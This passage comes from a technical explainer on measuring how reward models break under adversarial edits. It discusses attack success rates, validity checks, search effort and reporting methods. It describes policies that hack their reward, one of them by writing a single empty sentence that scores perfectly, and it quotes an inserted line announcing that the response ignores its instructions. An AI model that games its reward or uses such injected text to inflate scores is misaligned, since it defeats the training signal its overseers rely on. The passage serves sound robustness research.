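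4. **Validity.** Raters judge a random 100 of the 240 successful attacks. In 45 of them, the edited response is still better than the rejected one. The corrected success rate is 60% × 45%, or 27%.
5. **Interval.** The tester calculates the uncertainty from both the number of pairs and the number of rated attacks.

| Original score gap | Pairs | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
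| Below 0.5 | 120 | 108 (90%) | 36 (30%) |
| 0.5 to 2 | 160 | 96 (60%) | 11 (7%) |
| Above 2 | 120 | 36 (30%) | 1 (1%) |

Three-quarters of the random flips come from the closest pairs. The attack's 30% success rate on the pairs with the widest gaps is much harder to attribute to near-ties, although those flips still need a validity check.

For the interval, let $p$ be the raw flip rate among $n$ pairs and $v$ the valid share among $m$ rated attacks. The standard error of $pv$ is approximately

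$$\sqrt{\frac{p^2\,v(1-v)}{m}+\frac{v^2\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error here is 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 33%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ratings, so rating more of the successful attacks would narrow the interval more than attacking more pairs.

The interval does not account for rater errors. Suppose control texts show that raters accept 90% of valid edits but also 20% of invalid ones. If the observed share of valid edits is 45%, the true share is then $(0.45-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)$, or 36%, and the corrected success rate falls to 21%.

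### When to subtract the random flips

A flip caused by a harmless random edit is a real error by the reward model, so testers should not subtract the 12% as background noise. Such a flip is arguably more worrying than one found by a search, because ordinary variation in wording could produce it. A tester who wants to know how often the attack can cause a flip should report 27% and give the random-edit result separately.

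Subtracting the random-edit rate from the attack's rate is a reasonable way to measure how much the search adds, provided both rates count only valid flips. Suppose raters accept 30 of the 48 random flips, which is 7.5% of all pairs. The search then adds 27 − 7.5, or 19.5 percentage points. Subtracting the raw 12% would be a mistake, because the 27% already excludes damaging edits. Subtraction is also unjustified if the random edits do more damage than the attack's edits, as random tokens usually do.

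The tester can use a bootstrap to get an interval for the difference between the two rates. The formula above does not give this interval because the attack and the control use the same pairs, so their rates are not independent. For the bootstrap, the tester draws many new samples of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and repeats the whole calculation on each. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compare reward models this way, repeating every selection step within each sample.

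### Overreaction to small flaws

A defender of the original attack could object that these corrections exclude some real failures. A typo makes a response slightly worse, but a reward model that ranks an excellent answer below a poor one because of a typo is still defective.

The objection is sound and affects which validity standard to use. Suppose that in 25 of the 45 valid attacks the edited response is as good as before, and in the other 20 it is slightly worse but still better than the rejected response. Requiring unchanged quality would reduce the corrected success rate from 27% to 15%. It would also discard the 20 cases in which the reward model should have lowered the score but lowered it too much.

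To detect overreaction, the tester has to compare the change in score with the change in quality. One way is to have many raters compare the chosen response with the rejected one, before and after the edit. Suppose 80% prefer the chosen response at first and 77% still do after a typo. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a drop of about 0.18 in the score gap. If the reward model's predicted preference falls from 80% to 35%, its score gap has dropped by 2.0, about eleven times as much.

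Asking raters to compare the edited response directly with its original would work less well, because nearly everyone would choose the copy without the typo. If 95% did, the formula would imply a score gap of about 3, as large as the gap between a good answer and a poor one. The formula assumes that a rater's errors on the two texts are independent, which is unrealistic when the texts are almost identical.

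Overreaction can also occur without any flips. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed scores drastically while barely reducing accuracy, and they warn that this could make RLHF unstable.

Reward models use different scales, so a large drop in score does not always mean that a model is too sensitive to an edit. A model that deducts 2 points for a typo and 10 for a wrong answer may spread its scores widely. If it deducts only 0.5 for the wrong answer, however, it is penalizing the typo more than the wrong answer, which is a fault on any scale.

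## How narrow constraints and weak search understate brittleness

A strict constraint removes invalid edits, but it can also remove the texts on which a reward model makes its worst mistakes. A weak search misses mistakes on texts that the constraint allows. Both lower the attack success rate without making the reward model any better.

### Why a success rate can be zero

In the experiment that used a reward model as the gold judge, Bukharin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with attacks without an edit limit. They relabelled a set of preference pairs with the gold model, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, and attacked one of them. The table shows success rates on 128 test prompts. A "policy" is a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

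| Attack | Ordinary criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style, such as biblical prose | 0% | 0% |
| Policy trained too long on the target's score | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Policy trained to attack the target | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary criterion requires only opposite rankings, while the strict one requires an above-average score from the target and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Bukharin and colleagues call that range of gold scores the bottom 5%, but in a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.

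By a rough calculation, synonym swaps could rarely meet the strict criterion. Suppose they lower the gold score by half a standard deviation and raise the target's score by the same amount. Only the roughly 7% of responses with an initial gold score below −1.46 would end up low enough, and most of those would have started with a poor target score too. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, about 0.4% of responses would meet both conditions, or fewer than one in 128.

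The zero therefore describes how far synonym swaps can move a response. A sound reward model would also have produced a zero, but the trained attacker fooled this one on every prompt.

Removing the edit limit is not enough by itself. The policy that trained too long on the target's score could write anything, yet it did worse than TextFooler by the ordinary criterion. Bukharin and colleagues found that it often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Their successful attacker instead earned reward for text that the target scored above average and a second reward model scored very low, with the second score weighted about ten times as heavily. On the training prompts, it met the strict criterion 92.9% of the time. With equal weights the rate fell to 16.4%, and without the above-average requirement it fell to zero.

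The attacker also worked on public reward models. Human annotators confirmed that it succeeded in 100% of cases for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for the 70-billion Nemotron and 79% for the 340-billion Nemotron. The same annotators judged that TextFooler succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases, though model judges disagreed widely about its edits.

Even this attacker can miss text that both reward models overrate, because it looks for disagreement between them. After two rounds of retraining on the attacker's output, the target model resisted it, but other attacks might still have worked.

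### Distance and search effort

A test can also miss mistakes well within its constraint. Tamber and colleagues show this with a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query and, like a reward model, ranks texts by score. Their attack made string edits to an irrelevant passage and succeeded if the passage then ranked first.

| Retriever | 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 512 steps, 256 candidates per step |
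|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained on string edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks when tested with the weaker search, but it prevents only 22% with the stronger one. A tester who ran only the weaker search would have concluded that the defence nearly solved the problem.

However, the comparison does not separate the effect of trying more candidates from the effect of moving further from the original text. The stronger search can try about 131,000 candidates instead of about 8,000. It also runs for 512 steps instead of 128, and since edits accumulate from step to step, its final text can be much further from the original. To find out which change mattered, a tester would have to run the two missing combinations, 128 steps with the wide search and 512 steps with the narrow one.

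*JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on decision-making models, measures the effect of search effort more directly. A single proposed edit changed 13.1% of decisions, and the full search changed 43.2%. Every proposed edit went through the same review, so weaker checks do not explain the difference. Attacks that ended within 24 queries already changed 29.0% of decisions.

The number of queries needed also varied greatly with the kind of edit. Successful attacks that added arguments or commands took a median of 24 queries, while those that changed characters or words took a median of 109 to 578, depending on the method. A cap of 100 queries would have missed more than half of the successful character and word attacks. Weak search can therefore understate brittleness most in tests of small edits.

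### Inserted sentences and abnormal text

Edit budgets exclude whole kinds of failure, such as those caused by inserting a sentence. The sentence may look harmless and be easy to write, but inserting it can take a hundred character edits, and rules that count only replaced words usually forbid insertions.

Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences of 30 to 300 characters into chosen responses and counted any rise in score as a failure. In one case, a refusal to help build a slur generator scored higher once it began with an announcement that it was ignoring its instructions, followed by a line of code declaring a jailbreak.

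The undefended reward model made this kind of mistake for 2.33% of insertions, but an attacker can choose which sentence to insert. If each sentence had an independent 2.33% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would find at least one that worked about 90% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some responses are likely to be more vulnerable than others.

Training reward models to resist small edits did little to protect them against insertions. Training on string edits reduced the failure rate on insertions only from 2.33% to 1.79%, while training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.03%. Training on small shifts in the token embeddings raised it to about 4% at two of the three strengths tested.

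*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that unreadable text can outscore good answers on leading reward models. Such text is too far from a normal response to fall within any reasonable edit budget.

### What limits a policy in training

A policy in RLHF generates responses from scratch instead of making a few edits to a reference response. Its usual constraint, if it has one, is the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model by comparing probabilities, not wording. Some training runs leave the penalty out.

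Edit distance can be large even when the KL divergence from the starting model is zero. Two responses that the starting model writes to the same prompt may share hardly any words and be hundreds of edits apart, although the policy has not changed.

Now suppose the policy learns to open every response with a sentence that the starting model would have used once in a million responses, and otherwise writes as before. Its KL divergence is

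$$\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8 \text{ nats},$$

however long the sentence is. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with β at 0.01 and 0.02, after scaling the rewards to a standard deviation of about 1. Under the standard RLHF objective, the new opening would cost 0.14 or 0.28. If the reward model raised its score by half a standard deviation for that sentence, the policy would gain by using it every time.

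The penalty is larger for gibberish. For a fixed string of 100 tokens, each with an original probability of one in 100,000, it is about 1,150 nats, or 11.5 standard deviations of reward at the lower β. The penalty therefore discourages very abnormal text unless the reward model's error is enormous. It does much less to prevent bad behavior that already appears occasionally in the starting model's outputs, even when that behavior is many edits away from the response in the test.

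### The case for bounded tests

One could reply that a bounded test is meant to find particular faults quickly, not to find every failure, and that a fault is real even if a narrow test found it.

Fixed tests can locate specific weaknesses that an average score or a general attack success rate would miss. Fixed transformations in reWordBench showed that some reward models had learned to favour boxed answers. *HARVE* (2026) used a fixed set of response pairs to test eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On average they preferred the better response 68% to 84% of the time, but every model had at least one weak category. In the category containing responses stripped of hedges (words that express uncertainty), one 3-billion-parameter model chose the better response in only 21% of pairs.

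Bounded tests also require little compute. Scoring 100 edited versions of a response takes 100 runs of the reward model, whereas Bukharin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on 16 GPUs to train one attacking policy.

Fixing the faults that such tests find can also help in RLHF. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of string edits, gradient-guided swaps, shifts in token embeddings and inserted sentences. They then trained one policy with this reward model and another with an undefended one. At the lower β, a language-model judge preferred the first policy's response in 46.3% of comparisons and the second's in 42.6%. At the higher β, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The gains are modest but statistically significant. Small edits may account for only part of them, since the mixture also included inserted sentences.

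The reply justifies using bounded tests to find faults, but not to certify that a reward model is safe to optimise. A valid flip proves that a fault exists, but failing to find a flip doesn't prove that no permitted edit causes one, unless the tester has tried them all or proved a bound.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) drops the edit budget but keeps the validity condition. It uses the reward model to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Each new response must stay in its preference class, so a rejected response has to remain one that people would reject, but it need not resemble the original wording. Retraining on a small number of these failures improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average. This approach can reach more of the text that a policy might produce, but it depends heavily on the check that the class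 has stayed the same.

### Falling scores without a flip

Flip rates also miss edits that narrow the score gap without reversing the ranking. Reward Auditor (Zang and colleagues) is designed to detect such edits. Suppose an edit lowers the predicted preference for the chosen response by 5 to 9 percentage points in each of eight pairs, but never below 50%. The flip rate is zero. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, Reward Auditor gives each of the eight differences a random sign and recalculates their average relative to its standard error. Of the 256 possible sets of signs, only the original, with all eight drops, gives a result as large as the one observed, so the probability of such a result under the null hypothesis is 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

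With more pairs there are too many combinations to list, so the method draws $B$ random ones and counts the number $c$ that match or exceed the observed result. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

This avoids assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution, which Zang and colleagues found was often untrue.

They also checked whether their measure predicts RLHF results. For each of ten reward models, they trained one policy on clean data and one on perturbed data, and had GPT-4o compare the two. The more a reward model's confidence had dropped in the audit, the less often the policy trained on perturbed data won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy had no clear relation to the win rate (−0.261).

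This is encouraging, but the comparison favours their measure. They chose five models with low risk in the audit and five with high risk, which tends to strengthen the correlation. With only ten models, the correlation for accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.77 to 0.44.

### Reward models that ignore too much

A reward model that gave every response a score of 5 would pass every test that requires scores to stay the same. A model that scored responses only by word count would also pass, as long as the edits replaced words one for one. Stable scores are therefore desirable only if the model also lowers its score when a response gets worse.

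*Reward Under Attack* tests both properties in two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. The table compares the average score changes given earlier with those from two further tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Desired effect | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | None | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | None | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Large fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
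| Unjustified assumption added | Large fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | Large fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |

On the first two rows alone, both models look almost perfectly robust. The other rows show that the Skywork model often fails to penalise corrupted reasoning, and that neither model reliably penalises a solution that answers a different question. According to the paper's text, Skywork penalises this mismatch heavily and Qwen largely fails to, but the averages fall more for Qwen, so it is unclear which model does worse on this test.

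Training exposed these faults much more dramatically. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. With a smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model checks for errors, and this sentence contains none. A policy this small could not have solved many AIME problems in any case, but a sound reward model would not have given its wrong answers near-perfect scores.

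The Skywork experiment also shows why the choice of starting responses matters. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.02 on average. Rewording the trained policy's solutions to new problems lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 0.641 to 0.472. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the policy had also had time to find phrases that this model scores highly. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training. *Reward Under Attack* attributes that share to style and the rest to content, although the content was nearly always wrong. A tester could learn more by repeating a bounded test on responses from late in RLHF than by running it only on a standard benchmark.

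### What to report

A single attack success rate combines the reward model's faults with the tester's choice of limits. Reporting success at several distances from the original text and several levels of search effort remedies this. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) is a useful example for distance. It plots the share of AI judges' initially correct decisions that an attacker can reverse against the share of the text that the attacker may write. It also reports the share of text at which the curve has completed half its rise.

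Let $F(d,n)$ be the share of a reward model's correctly ranked pairs that flip when an attack may change at most $d$ words and try at most $n$ candidates. The figures below are invented.

| Most words changed | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | Valid share at 10,000 | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 9% | 16% | 20% | 70% | 14% |
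| 20 | 3% | 12% | 31% | 60% | 40% | 24% |

A study that allowed five-word edits and 100 candidates would report a 9% success rate, but the full table shows that more search would have doubled this figure. In the top row, success has levelled off, so further search would probably add little for two-word edits. Success is still rising in the bottom row, so 60% is only a lower limit on the success rate for that kind of edit.

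The last two columns are necessary because looser limits allow more invalid edits. Increasing the limit from five words to twenty triples the raw success rate but raises the valid rate only from 14% to 24%. Even the valid rate may be too low, because an attack that stops at an invalid flip might have found a valid one if it had continued. The tester should also run a separate search for each distance, because a search that can change twenty words is not optimized to find the best two-word edit.

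The number of edits needed for the first success adds detail, but an attack that fails after 512 steps shows only that it needed more than 512. Statisticians call such a value censored. The next table uses the results of Tamber and colleagues for string edits on their own reward model, with the third column calculated from the first two.

| Training on string edits | Success within 512 steps | Mean steps, failures counted as 512 | Mean steps, successes only | Median steps |
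|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 98 | 68 | Below 512 |
| Medium | 67.0% | 256 | 130 | Below 512 |
| High | 29.7% | 408 | 162 | Above 512 |

Counting each failed attack as 512 steps makes a model with the strongest training look, on average, about four times as hard to defeat as a model with none. Leaving out the failed attacks lowers this to 2.4 times, because only the easiest cases remain. Both averages understate the true number of steps. The median is safer, though when fewer than half of the attacks succeed, it can only be reported as "more than 512". If attacks stopped at different limits, the tester can use the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the share of attacks that would still be unsuccessful at each step, based on those still running at that point.

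Finally, the tester should report results on edits that ought to change the score. A simple way is to make two copies of each response, one with a harmless edit and one with a damaging edit of similar size, and count how often the harmless copy scores higher, with ties counting as half. In the sentence about boiling water, changing "on a mountain" to "on a hilltop" is nearly harmless, while changing "100" to "200" is damaging. A good reward model should come close to 100% on this measure. One whose scores don't change with either edit gets 50%, even if its flip rate is zero.
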